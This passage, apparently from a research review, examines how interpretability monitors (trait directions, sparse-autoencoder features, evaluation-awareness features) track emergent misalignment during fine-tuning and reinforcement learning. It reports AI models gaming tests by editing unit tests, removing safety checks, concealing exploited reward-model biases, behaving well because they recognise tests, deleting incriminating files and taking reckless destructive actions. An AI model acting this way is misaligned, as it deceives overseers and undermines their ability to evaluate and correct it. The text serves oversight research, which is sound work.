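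The seven directions also don't seem to cause misalignment. Soligo's group published six steering vectors that induce misalignment in Qwen 2.5 14B. On average, 0.34% of their squared length lay in the space spanned by the seven trait directions, which is within the range for random directions. The monitor therefore detects correlates of misalignment that are nearly orthogonal to the directions known to produce it in that model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) provide the causal evidence that the monitor lacks. In Qwen2.5 models, they found a persona direction whose removal cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Transplanting it into a model that shared only pretraining with its source produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

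A detector can work well without identifying a cause as long as the correlation holds, but the correlation might fail if training produced the same behaviour through a different mechanism. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised a fixed set of internal features during fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%. Under prolonged training the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. Nghiem and colleagues did not suppress any features in their runs, so their results don't show whether seven frozen directions would detect misalignment that returned in this way.

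## Tracking sparse-autoencoder features through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A monitor built on seven trait directions can only detect changes along those seven. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break activations down into thousands or millions of directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. Researchers can check which directions became more active during training, then work out what they mean.

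### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a few active features and then rebuilds the activation from them. The TopK version computes

z = TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

The list z usually has many more entries than x, but TopK keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices until the copy x̂ is close to x. Each entry of z is a latent, which many papers call a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. To interpret a latent, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly and check which tokens its direction makes the model more likely to write.

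OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on middle-layer activations of the base model, using about 136 billion tokens.

The SAE keeps only the k strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, so a latent's activation, unlike a projection, also depends on how strong the other latents are. Suppose k is 2 and three latents have strengths of 5, 4 and 1 before the cut. Their activations are 5, 4 and 0. If training raises the third strength to 4.5, the activations become 5, 0 and 4.5, and the second latent seems to have vanished although its strength hasn't changed. A latent's activation may therefore fall only because others have risen.

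Two SAEs trained separately also number their latents differently, so latent 10 in one has no particular relation to latent 10 in the other. The studies below avoid this by applying one SAE to every checkpoint they compare. That assumes the SAE still describes the later checkpoints well, which becomes less safe as training goes on. (Crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for two models, are an alternative.)

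### Finding the latents behind emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues studied what changed inside GPT-4o when fine-tuning on bad answers in one narrow domain made it broadly misaligned. They ran the original model and nine misaligned fine-tunes on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They numbered the latents by their average increase across the nine models, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

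A latent's activation can rise without influencing behaviour, so the researchers tested the top 1,000 latents by adding each one's direction to GPT-4o's activations. They selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%. Subtracting these latents' directions from the misaligned models' activations reduced misalignment.

The researchers interpreted the latents only at this point. The strongest, #10, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, activated on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text and, in chat logs, on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Steering with it made GPT-4o talk like a comically evil villain. Six of the other nine were related to sarcasm, including one for bad advice meant as satire. The directions of these sarcasm latents were correlated but far from identical.

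The ten latents also had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously bad advice tended to increase the activation of sarcasm latents, and fine-tuning on subtly bad advice increased the activation of one for understatement. The set of active latents therefore provides some information about the kind of misalignment, which a single overall misalignment rate cannot. Wang and colleagues describe this link as suggestive, and they trained only one model per dataset for part of the analysis.

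### Where the toxic persona latent and the score disagree

The increase in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned models in the main comparison, even with a single prompt. This test is easier than it sounds, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents and choose which to examine. They did not use the models trained on subtly bad advice for the ranking, but those models' training data came from the same generation procedure.

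The cases where the latent and the misalignment score disagree are more informative.

| What GPT-4o was fine-tuned on | Misalignment score | Toxic persona latent |
|---|---|---|
| Data with 5% bad answers | 0% | Substantial rise |
| Code that cheats on its tests | 0% | Moderate rise |
| Human-written answers | Sometimes high, with incoherence | Little change |

For the first row, Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. The misalignment score first rose above zero when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The latent had already risen substantially at 5% in both cases. But the researchers trained a separate model on each mixture and compared the resulting models, so the result doesn't show that the latent rises before the behaviour during a single training run.

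It does show that the latent is more sensitive than the score, perhaps partly because the score is coarse. The grader defines misalignment narrowly, so a model still scores zero if its answers have become only slightly worse, whereas a latent's average activation can rise by any amount. Someone who labels models by their score would have to count an alarm at 5% as a false positive. Calling the alarm a warning requires evidence that the model misbehaves in a way the score missed.

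The second row supplies such evidence for a different model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that passes its unit tests by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. This is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how training measures success. The resulting model scored 0% on the main test, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a model trained on honest code, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. Other tests found that the model more often misbehaved by answering questions confidently when it lacked the tools to do so, removing safety checks while optimising a program, and making up events later than its training data.

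Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent increased the second and third of these behaviours but not the first. Two latents that the researchers found by repeating the procedure on the reward-hacking model were more specific. The deception latent was the second most effective at producing unfounded confidence about tools, and the latent for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at causing the removal of safety checks. A latent chosen for one kind of misalignment can thus give some indication of another kind, though it may not be the best detector for it.

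Wang and colleagues also tracked deceptive behaviours step by step through reinforcement learning in a reward-hacking version of o3-mini, where both false confidence and sabotage of safety checks increased. But they reported the latent only for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether the latent or the behaviours changed first.

The third row shows the opposite disagreement, with higher misalignment scores but little change in the toxic persona latent. After five to ten steps of fine-tuning on answers written by people, some models scored as moderately or highly misaligned while also becoming incoherent. One model, trained on ordinary Python functions, suggested urinating on one's own lawn to keep a neighbour off it. When the researchers excluded models with more than 5% incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. They think this is a separate effect,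 in which a slightly broken model produces odd text and the grader counts some of it as malicious. If so, the latent was a better guide than the misalignment score. But it would not have flagged these models for a developer who cares about harmful answers whatever their cause.

Wang and colleagues say that their audit was relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that produced it, and could grade it automatically. A misaligned persona should also be one of the largest changes inside the model after a brief, narrow fine-tune. To see how much depended on knowing the misbehaviour, they ranked the latents again using only activations on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But choosing among those 100 by steering still requires a behaviour to measure, and the researchers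 leave open whether the method could find a problem nobody had seen.

### What changes under reinforcement learning

Training for an ordinary purpose changes many features unrelated to values, and these changes can easily obscure changes in the features that are related. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the features of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it learned mathematics. (This is a different group from the one that studied the refusal direction.) They trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same problem, and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps.

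They then trained one SAE with 12,288 latents on activations pooled from all 13 checkpoints and froze it. The activations came from the last token of each prompt, in layer 27 of 28. For a latent f, the drift is

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0),

where ā_f(t) is the latent's mean activation over the prompts at checkpoint t, and T is the final checkpoint. A positive drift means that training amplified the latent.

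Pooling lets the SAE learn features that appear only late in training, which an SAE trained on the starting model might lack. However, researchers must have every checkpoint before they can train the pooled SAE, so they can use it to study a finished run but not to detect problems during one.

The features changed gradually, and most of the change was in about ten latents. About 86% of the total amplification happened in the first 50 steps. The late layers changed most, but the reported sizes conflict. In one analysis, the maximum drift at layer 27 is 0.060, but in another, a single latent at that layer drifts by 0.47. The difference may come from separately trained SAEs, but the researchers don't reconcile the figures, so the direction and order of the changes are more trustworthy than their sizes.

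Du and colleagues also correlated each latent's mean activation with the training reward across checkpoints and kept those with a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. A latent that responds to paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93, and one that responds to the start of a new reasoning step had 0.92. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link to reward than they seem. If 13 checkpoints were independent, about 1 in 1,000 latents with no relation to reward would still pass the 0.8 threshold, or about a dozen out of 12,288. But successive checkpoints are not independent, and reward tends to rise through a run, so any latent that drifts steadily in one direction will correlate strongly with it.

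The paper doesn't report what share of the changing features concern format. Across the two analyses, the researchers describe seven amplified latents. Six mark layout, such as line breaks, section breaks, the edges of mathematical notation and the start of a step, and the seventh responds to arithmetic operators. Of the two suppressed latents in their main list, one responds to the objects and units in a problem and the other to connecting text. The pattern is clear among these nine, but the researchers chose which latents to describe, and at least one of the most amplified has no published label.

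The reward explains much of this, because the model received it only if the correct answer appeared inside a required wrapper. Better formatting was therefore an easy way to earn more reward. The researchers tested this by adding the amplified latents' directions to the original model.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
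| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering with a few layout features reproduced the apparent gain from training. The abstract says that steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but in these figures it does slightly better than training, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Longer training did add some real ability. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy in any format was 40.8%, up from 30.0% at the start of that experiment.

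The layout result matters for finding value-relevant features this way, because a latent that rises smoothly with reward, and raises the score when added to the original model, may still only control line breaks. The researchers could tell because they graded correctness and format separately. The equivalent for sycophancy or deception would be to measure the trait in answers matched for length and layout.

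A mean activation at one token can also miss changes that matter. The researchers found a small set of latents that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing these latents cut accuracy on a set of school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of format latents changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. But forcing the arithmetic latents to be active in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added. These latents stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the original. A measurement at the end of the prompt misses this difference because it is taken before the answer begins.

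Two other results limit how far one can trust individual latents. The SAE left 52–54% of the variance in the activations unexplained at every checkpoint. When the researchers trained other kinds of SAE on the same activations, the most amplified directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.30 across SAEs, compared with 0.05 for random directions. Layout features also rose in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the causal tests on those models were inconclusive. The study did not track any value-relevant traits.

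### Concealment at three stages of training

A trait may also depend on different features at different stages. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, a small independent study that has not been peer reviewed, offers a possible example. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it. The study used three LoRA adapters for Llama 3.3 70B from a public replication of an Anthropic experiment. The first adapter was trained on documents describing the biases of the reward models used in training, the second was trained to exploit those biases, and the third was trained to avoid admitting this under questioning.

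Hoffend ran the same concealing and confessing answers through all three and subtracted a feature's mean activation on the confessions from its mean on the concealing answers. These are the differences for four features.

| Stage | Feature 33404 | Feature 53054 | Feature 6725 | Feature 57634 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reading about biases | 0.0493 | −0.0002 | 0.0000 | −0.0173 |
| After learning to exploit them | 0.0045 | −0.0046 | 0.0001 | −0.0369 |
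| After training against questioning | 0.0168 | 0.0398 | 0.0122 | 0.0171 |

Features 53054 and 6725, which Hoffend associates with polite deflection and stock self-descriptions, separated the two kinds of answer only at the last stage. A detector built on feature 33404 at the first stage would have lost about 90% of its signal by the second stage.

The pattern is suggestive at best. Hoffend picked these four from 43 features that an earlier analysis had linked to concealment in the deceptive model. That analysis appears to have used the fully trained model, which would have favoured features that are strong at the last stage. The answers were also fixed texts, processed without the questions that prompted them, so the differences show how each version of the model represents concealment in someone else's text, not how much it would conceal. Hoffend acknowledges that the statistical tests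 did not account for the pairing of the answers and that the study did not test causation.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Public evidence about features during a developer's full post-training comes mainly from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares an early post-training snapshot with the final model. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on others. It then ranked features by how much their average activation had risen on several sets of prompts.

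Some of those prompts were honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. The feature that rose most on the honeypots responds to fake or suspicious content, and another in the top ten responds to machine-generated text. A feature for fictional content and one for discussions of AI safety rose on a related test about blackmail. Anthropic interprets all four as signs of evaluation awareness, or recognition that a scenario is a test. For the honeypots, it measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own written remarks about being tested cannot have caused the rise.

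This interpretation needs a lot of judgement, because the other features in the top ten include ones for refusals, harmful instructions, colons in structured data and web programming code. On ordinary chat questions, nearly all the features that rose most were about conversation format, such as the colon after the word that introduces the user. They resemble the layout features in the small Qwen model. The features showed almost no change on random pretraining documents, so they had not risen on every kind of text.

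Some changes suggest better behaviour. On questions designed to test sycophancy, features for factual explanation became more active, which matches behavioural tests showing that the model had become less sycophantic. On the honeypots, a feature for mystical and often harmful AI personas became less active, as did one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a hint that post-training had suppressed alternative, misaligned characters.

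A second method compared the models' outputs. Anthropic took the numbers from which the final model chooses its next token and pushed them further away from an earlier model's:

amplified = final + α·(final − earlier).

With α above zero, the amplified model described the scenarios as tests more often, and often sooner. So the tendency was present in the output probabilities even in some answers where the final model had not mentioned a test.

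#### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the features

In over 80% of 100 honeypots, the final model said it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none. Anthropic then steered against 14 directions it associated with evaluation awareness, one at a time. Ten came from the SAE and four from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and another as real.

Every direction reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Some also led to misaligned actions, usually in 1–5% of scenarios and at most in 8–9%. Ten random SAE directions of the same strength reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. Steering raised misalignment to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but did not raise it in scenarios about financial crime.

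Anthropic concludes that the model probably behaved better on such tests partly because of the rise of the fake-content feature during post-training. If so, a drop in the misalignment rate between checkpoints can overstate how much the model has improved, and tracking this feature helps to interpret the drop, even though nobody would list it as a value. The same steering had a stronger effect on the early snapshot, sometimes raising its misalignment rate above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic infers from this that the model also improved during training in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

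However, the features were poor predictors of whether an individual answer would be misaligned. Anthropic sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the early snapshot and checked whether the features could separate aligned from misaligned answers when neither mentioned a test. The features performed better than chance, but weakly, and were weaker still when Anthropic used activations from the prompt alone. A feature can therefore contribute to a change between two snapshots while explaining little of the variation between individual answers.

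The steering results also have other possible explanations. A direction might combine evaluation awareness with good conduct, in which case suppressing it would remove both. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of its usual reasoning, and Anthropic says the intervention may have damaged its ability to reason. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error.

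#### The criticism and the next model

Anthropic later disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that Sonnet 4.5's training had included prompts resembling honeypots. An outside researcher running similar steering experiments objected that developers shouldn't train a model on synthetic honeypots and then use them to evaluate it. The disclosure also suggests a simpler explanation for the rise in the fake-content feature. The model may have seen many such scenarios in training and learned to recognize them.

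Anthropic left these prompts out for Opus 4.5. It mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but suppressing the related directions now had little effect on its misalignment rate. The same critic guessed that the model no longer relied on thoughts of being tested as a reminder to behave well. Alternatively, the steering may have been too weak. The critic pointed out that Anthropic had steered at only one layer, and suggested steering at several until the model stopped mentioning tests. Another commenter replied that even then, the model might still recognize tests without mentioning them. The experiments so far can't distinguish these explanations, because the main check on whether the steering has worked is what the model says.

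### Monitoring during training in later Claude models

Later system cards use SAE features alongside other tools. In the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used them with attribution graphs, which map how features contribute to an output. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored activations on many transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of that card, an automated system found SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and periodically sampled transcripts during post-training. Another page of the summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, says that the SAE was trained on a post-training snapshot, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used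 the same kind of monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7.

This measurement differs from the comparison of snapshots in Sonnet 4.5. When two snapshots process the same prompts, a change in a feature comes from the weights. In training transcripts, the tasks and the model's answers change as well, so a deception feature might become more common only because later tasks offer more chances to deceive. But the transcripts contain what the model did during training, including rare episodes that a fixed set of prompts would probably miss. A developer could get some of both benefits by storing a sample of transcripts and running it through earlier and later checkpoints.

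*Claude Mythos Preview*, an independent wiki page, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. That figure covers one model and doesn't show a trend over training. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports substantial evaluation awareness that the model doesn't always put into words. It also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates that it recognises these actions as transgressive. A model can recognise that an action is wrong without declining to take it, much as harmfulness and refusal can be separate in smaller models. A rising "wrongdoing" feature might therefore accompany either more misconduct or a better ability to recognise it, and steering is one way to find out which.

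Anthropic has also developed a tool that describes activations in ordinary language instead of as a list of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these descriptions indicated evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. They also indicated it in tests where the model almost never mentioned being tested. The low rate in real conversations is a useful check that the tool does not find evaluation awareness everywhere, but the check is indirect because nobody has an independent record of what a model recognised but did not say.

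## Whether the internal signal comes before the behaviour

"Early warning" can mean that a monitor detects existing misalignment using few resources. It can also mean that the monitor responds to a smaller dose of bad data than a behavioural test does, as the toxic persona latent did when only 5% of GPT-4o's training answers were bad. Or it can mean that the monitor's signal changes before the behaviour does within a single training run. Only this last kind gives a developer time to act before the model becomes misaligned, and responding to a small dose doesn't show that the signal changes first.

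Some changes can be forecast before training starts. *Knowingly Wrong* ran training sets with different amounts of false content through the unmodified model and projected the activations onto eight persona vectors. In all four domains, the projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with the amount of false content, and the same three traits shifted most after fine-tuning. A developer could screen a dataset this way, but the projections reflect how false the data is and can't predict when the model will change.

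Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted which questions would bring out evil answers after training on harmful data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to questions that were closer to the average training example in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This method also predicts which questions will bring out the misbehaviour, but not when in training it will appear.

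### Measuring lead time

Nghiem and colleagues, who built the seven-trait monitor, define lead time as

lead = T_danger − T_alarm,

where T_danger is the first training step at which the measured misalignment rate exceeds 6%, and T_alarm is the first at which the monitor's prediction does. A positive lead means that the alarm came first.

The choice of thresholds can make a monitor's alarm come before the behaviour. Suppose the misalignment rate rises from zero by half a percentage point per step and a monitor predicts it perfectly. If the alarm sounds at a predicted 3% but the researchers call a model dangerous only at 6%, the alarm sounds at step 6, six steps before the model counts as dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues avoid this by using 6% for both, but the alarm will still sound early if the monitor overestimates a model's misalignment.

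Lowering the alarm threshold also produces more false alarms. In the long fine-tuning runs, the alarm for Qwen flagged none of the checkpoints from benign training when the threshold was a 50% predicted probability of danger. At 40% it flagged a quarter of them, and at 30% it flagged 73%.

Sampling noise can make T_danger too late or too early. With 72 usable answers, a checkpoint needs five misaligned ones to exceed 6%. If the answers are independent, a model with a true rate of 7% gives fewer than five about 43% of the time. The behavioural test may then cross the threshold a checkpoint late, which makes the monitor look early. A model with a true rate of 4% gives five or more about 16% of the time, so the test can also cross the threshold too soon and hide a real lead by the monitor.

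Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely anyone can order events. With measurements every ten steps, an alarm from the internal signal and a behavioural change that first appear at the same checkpoint could have happened almost ten steps apart, in either order. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights, the internal drift levelled off by step 10, so most of the shift was over by the first measurement after training began. A lead measured in steps also doesn't carry over between training methods. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment appear in far fewer steps under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning.

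### The seven-trait monitor's timing

Of the 36 held-out runs, 24 became dangerous. The alarm came before the behavioural change in four of these, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. Individual runs ranged from ten steps late to 20 steps early.

All four early alarms came from training on risky financial advice, where the mean lead was 10 steps for Llama, 3.3 for Qwen, and zero for Mistral and Gemma. The published error counts show that the alarm was 10 steps early in all three Llama runs. In Qwen it was 20 steps early in one run and 10 steps late in another. The only other late alarms were in Gemma's three runs on subtle misinformation, where each was 10 steps late.

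Such agreement between random seeds suggests that the timing depends more on the combination of model and dataset than on chance. On this dataset, Llama's activations may have changed before its behaviour did, or the monitor may overestimate Llama's misalignment. The lead times don't show which explanation is correct.

The monitor's five false alarms were its four early alarms counted by checkpoint, all in runs that later crossed the danger threshold. The Qwen run with the 20-step lead had two flagged checkpoints. Scoring each checkpoint separately therefore counts a correct early warning as an error. A monitor that gave long, reliable warnings would have a high false positive rate on this measure, so a study of early warning also needs to report false alarms per run. The monitor had no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe, though those runs were an easy test.

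The test with matched benign and reckless sports advice gives little sign that the internal signal comes before the behaviour. Across 24 runs, the monitor missed six of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged two of 216 safe ones. All six missed checkpoints had measured misalignment rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, just above the threshold, where a slightly late alarm or a noisy label would produce a miss.

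We should expect a lead near zero from this design. The random forest learns to predict a checkpoint's misalignment rate from the same checkpoint's readings, so a perfect version would have a lead of exactly zero in every run. To test for forecasting, researchers could instead train it to predict the rate 20 or 50 steps later, then check whether it beats a forecast from the current misalignment rate alone. Nghiem and colleagues report no such test. Their runs also left little room for a long lead, since the runs that became dangerous averaged only about four safe checkpoints each.

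Even if activations don't change before behaviour does, a monitor that reads them can catch a change sooner than a behavioural test, because it takes little enough compute to run more often. Suppose a developer tests behaviour every 50 steps and reads activations every ten. A change at a random moment would go unnoticed for an average of 25 steps with the behavioural test, but for only five with a monitor that detects it at the next reading. Nghiem and colleagues don't claim that their monitor gives consistent advance warning.

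### Hallucination scores before evil scores

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) claim a much longer lead in *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, but the lead is between two behaviours. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on medical and mathematical data, with a normal, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version of each, for six runs in total. Every two steps, GPT-4.1-mini scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for evil. Both scores require generated answers and a judge, so the study doesn't test whether anything inside the model changed first.

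In the medical runs with bad data, the hallucination score began to rise at step 2 and the evil score at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the evil score had reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one. Park and colleagues conclude that hallucination precedes malicious behaviour by 18 to 22 checkpoints and that this gap gives developers time to intervene.

They don't define the lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, and it can't be the gap between the two onsets. The first onset was at step 2, and the evil score was already rising at steps 14 to 16, which is only six or seven checkpoints later at two steps per checkpoint. They place the hallucination peak at checkpoints 10 to 30 and the evil peak at checkpoints 15 to 40, so the lead might be the distance between the peaks. If so, it doesn't measure the time available for intervention, because the model was already giving evil answers by checkpoint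 10.

The order of the two onsets is still informative, but hallucination would be an unspecific warning sign. In the mathematics runs, the hallucination score rose above 60 while evil stayed below 0.75%, so a developer who stopped training at the first rise would have reacted to a false alarm. Wang and colleagues found that hallucination increased with any amount of fine-tuning, benign or malicious, and corrected for this by subtracting the score of a model trained on secure code. The order in the medical runs also has a simple explanation. A model trained on false medical answers is learning to state falsehoods, so its hallucination score partly measures how well it has learned its training task, while its evil score measures how far the effect has spread beyond that task.

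### What early stopping leaves for an alarm to do

Schreiber and Goldstein measured that difference directly in models fine-tuned on insecure code. At about eight checkpoints over 40 steps, they tested how well each model had learned to write insecure code and how misaligned it was on unrelated prompts. To measure misalignment, they had the model complete each of 240 neutral sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions. They called a checkpoint safe if its scores were not significantly worse than those of the same model trained on secure code.

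The table covers the seven runs in which the model became misaligned.

| Model | Last safe step | Share of task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

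On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Stopping training in time would therefore have prevented most of the broad harm with little loss in task performance, but because the task was to write insecure code, the models would still have written insecure code. Misalignment may also have begun somewhat earlier than the table shows, because a small rise can fail to reach statistical significance. In a medical version of the experiment, early stopping avoided the spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

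The right time to stop training is hard to know in advance, and it differed by a factor of two between the two Qwen3-235B runs, which used the same data and settings. A developer could stop when task performance levels off, without reading any activations, but the plateau is visible only at later checkpoints, and DeepSeek-V3.1 degraded sharply after step 8. In two of the seven runs, misalignment appeared before the model had learned 90% of the task. An internal warning signal would be most useful in cases like these, and would also replace the 720 completions that the behavioural test requires at every checkpoint.

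For this purpose, the internal signal doesn't have to come before the behaviour. If it appears at the checkpoint where the behaviour changes, the developer can return to the previous checkpoint and lose a few steps of training. Even a signal that is reliably one checkpoint late would work if the developer goes back two. Early warning matters more when going back can't undo the harm, for example if a model has access to outside systems while it trains.

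Nobody has yet shown that early stopping and internal monitoring work together. Schreiber and Goldstein leave the combination to future work. They found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, whereas Nghiem and colleagues' timing results come from models with 7 to 9 billion.

### Measures without a direction

Some researchers look for a sudden internal change of any kind instead of movement along a chosen trait direction. A 2025 study by Edward Turner and colleagues had reported such a transition in the LoRA weights, and Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce it across their alternating rounds of risky and safe training. For LoRA weights v_t at step t, they computed

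cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t).

The value is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle, and +1 if they reverse. There was an isolated sharp turn in the first risky round. Otherwise, the value oscillated throughout training, more strongly in later rounds, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

Gradient norms, which measure how strongly each batch of examples pushes on the weights, did no better. They showed one isolated spike near step 200 and were otherwise lower on safe data than on risky data. That difference could arise because the original safe answers were longer, and averaging over more tokens can make gradients smaller. The study shows that these signals are unreliable, but it used one 14-billion-parameter model and drew most of its results from one dataset, so it doesn't rule out that they work in some cases.

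In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) measured how the shape of the activation space changes. They ran 750 prompts through each checkpoint of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and treated the last-token activations as a cloud of points. Persistent homology links all points within some distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance and records when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Comparing these records between successive checkpoints shows how fast the shape is changing.

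The models learned from human preference data chosen to make them more helpful, more harmless, or both. In all of them, the shape of the internal representations changed fastest early in training, around step 20 in Gemma 3 1B, and then settled. This peak came at the same time as the fastest change in the models' output probabilities, or sometimes slightly before it. Even when it came first, it would have been useless as a warning, because the three training objectives were indistinguishable at that stage (p = 0.92) and clear differences appeared only towards the end. In the three models without prior instruction training, refusal of harmful prompts stayed at about 2–3% throughout, so even a large early change in shape need not lead to a visible change in safety.

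Measures such as activation distance respond to everything that training changes, and alignment may be a small part of that. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment made up only about 3% of the total behavioural shift and degraded last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. For example, if training moves an activation by 10 units in directions unrelated to a trait and then by 3 units along the trait direction, the total distance rises from 10 to √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4. Ordinary variation could easily hide this 4% increase, but the projection on the trait direction goes from 0 to 3.

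The comparisons by Nghiem and colleagues fit this explanation. Flagging dangerous checkpoints by the overall size of the LoRA update missed 50.2% of them, about twice as many as flagging them by activation distance. Distance ranked the held-out checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.959, but the only held-out runs that stayed safe had hardly moved. In the matched sports experiment, the seven trait readings together moved 72% as far in Llama's benign runs as in its reckless ones. Relative to the length of its starting activation, Llama moved further when trained on safe advice than any of the other three models did when trained on reckless advice. No single limit on drift could therefore have separated safe from dangerous training across these models. The monitor, which also uses the direction of drift, predicted low misalignment for every benign run at its final checkpoint.

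A direction has this advantage only if it correlates with misalignment in the model being monitored. Li and colleagues found no general misalignment direction that transferred between different misaligned models. This conflicts with Nadaf, who found shared structure among three Qwen fine-tunes. Until that disagreement is resolved, a developer would need to test a direction against behaviour on several kinds of harmful data before using it to decide when to raise an alarm.

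## How trait directions form and rotate during pretraining and post-training

Most of the monitors described so far take a direction from the starting model and keep it fixed for a few hundred training steps. Pretraining OLMo-3-7B took over 1.4 million steps, and several stages of post-training followed, so a direction taken at one point has far more time to go out of date. OLMo-3's published checkpoints let researchers measure how much the direction changes.

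### Persona vectors in OLMo-3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues at EPFL extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in a pretraining run of about 6 trillion tokens. By about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of the run, the vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness could steer the checkpoint they came from. Humour took longer, and even at the end of pretraining its vector raised the trait score by only 5 points out of 100. Directions for these traits may have formed even earlier, because the method only works once the model can write coherent text.

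At 21 billion tokens, the researchers had the model continue a sentence about how Alex, the character in their prompts, deals with business competitors. The unsteered model wrote that Alex made things nobody else could make, but when steered with the evil vector it wrote that he killed his competitors. From the first usable checkpoint onwards, steering a checkpoint with its own evil vector raised its trait score by 9 to 20 points, with no clear upward trend across checkpoints.

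The direction kept changing, however. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining, and the cosine rose steadily at later checkpoints. Most of the change came early, even though the early checkpoints were often less than 10 billion tokens apart and some late ones were trillions apart, so the direction turned much faster per token at the start. Some of the early difference may be noise, since few answers passed the filter at the early checkpoints. The choice of judge matters less, because vectors built with a different judge had cosines of at least 0.93 with the originals.

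### What early vectors do to the finished chat model

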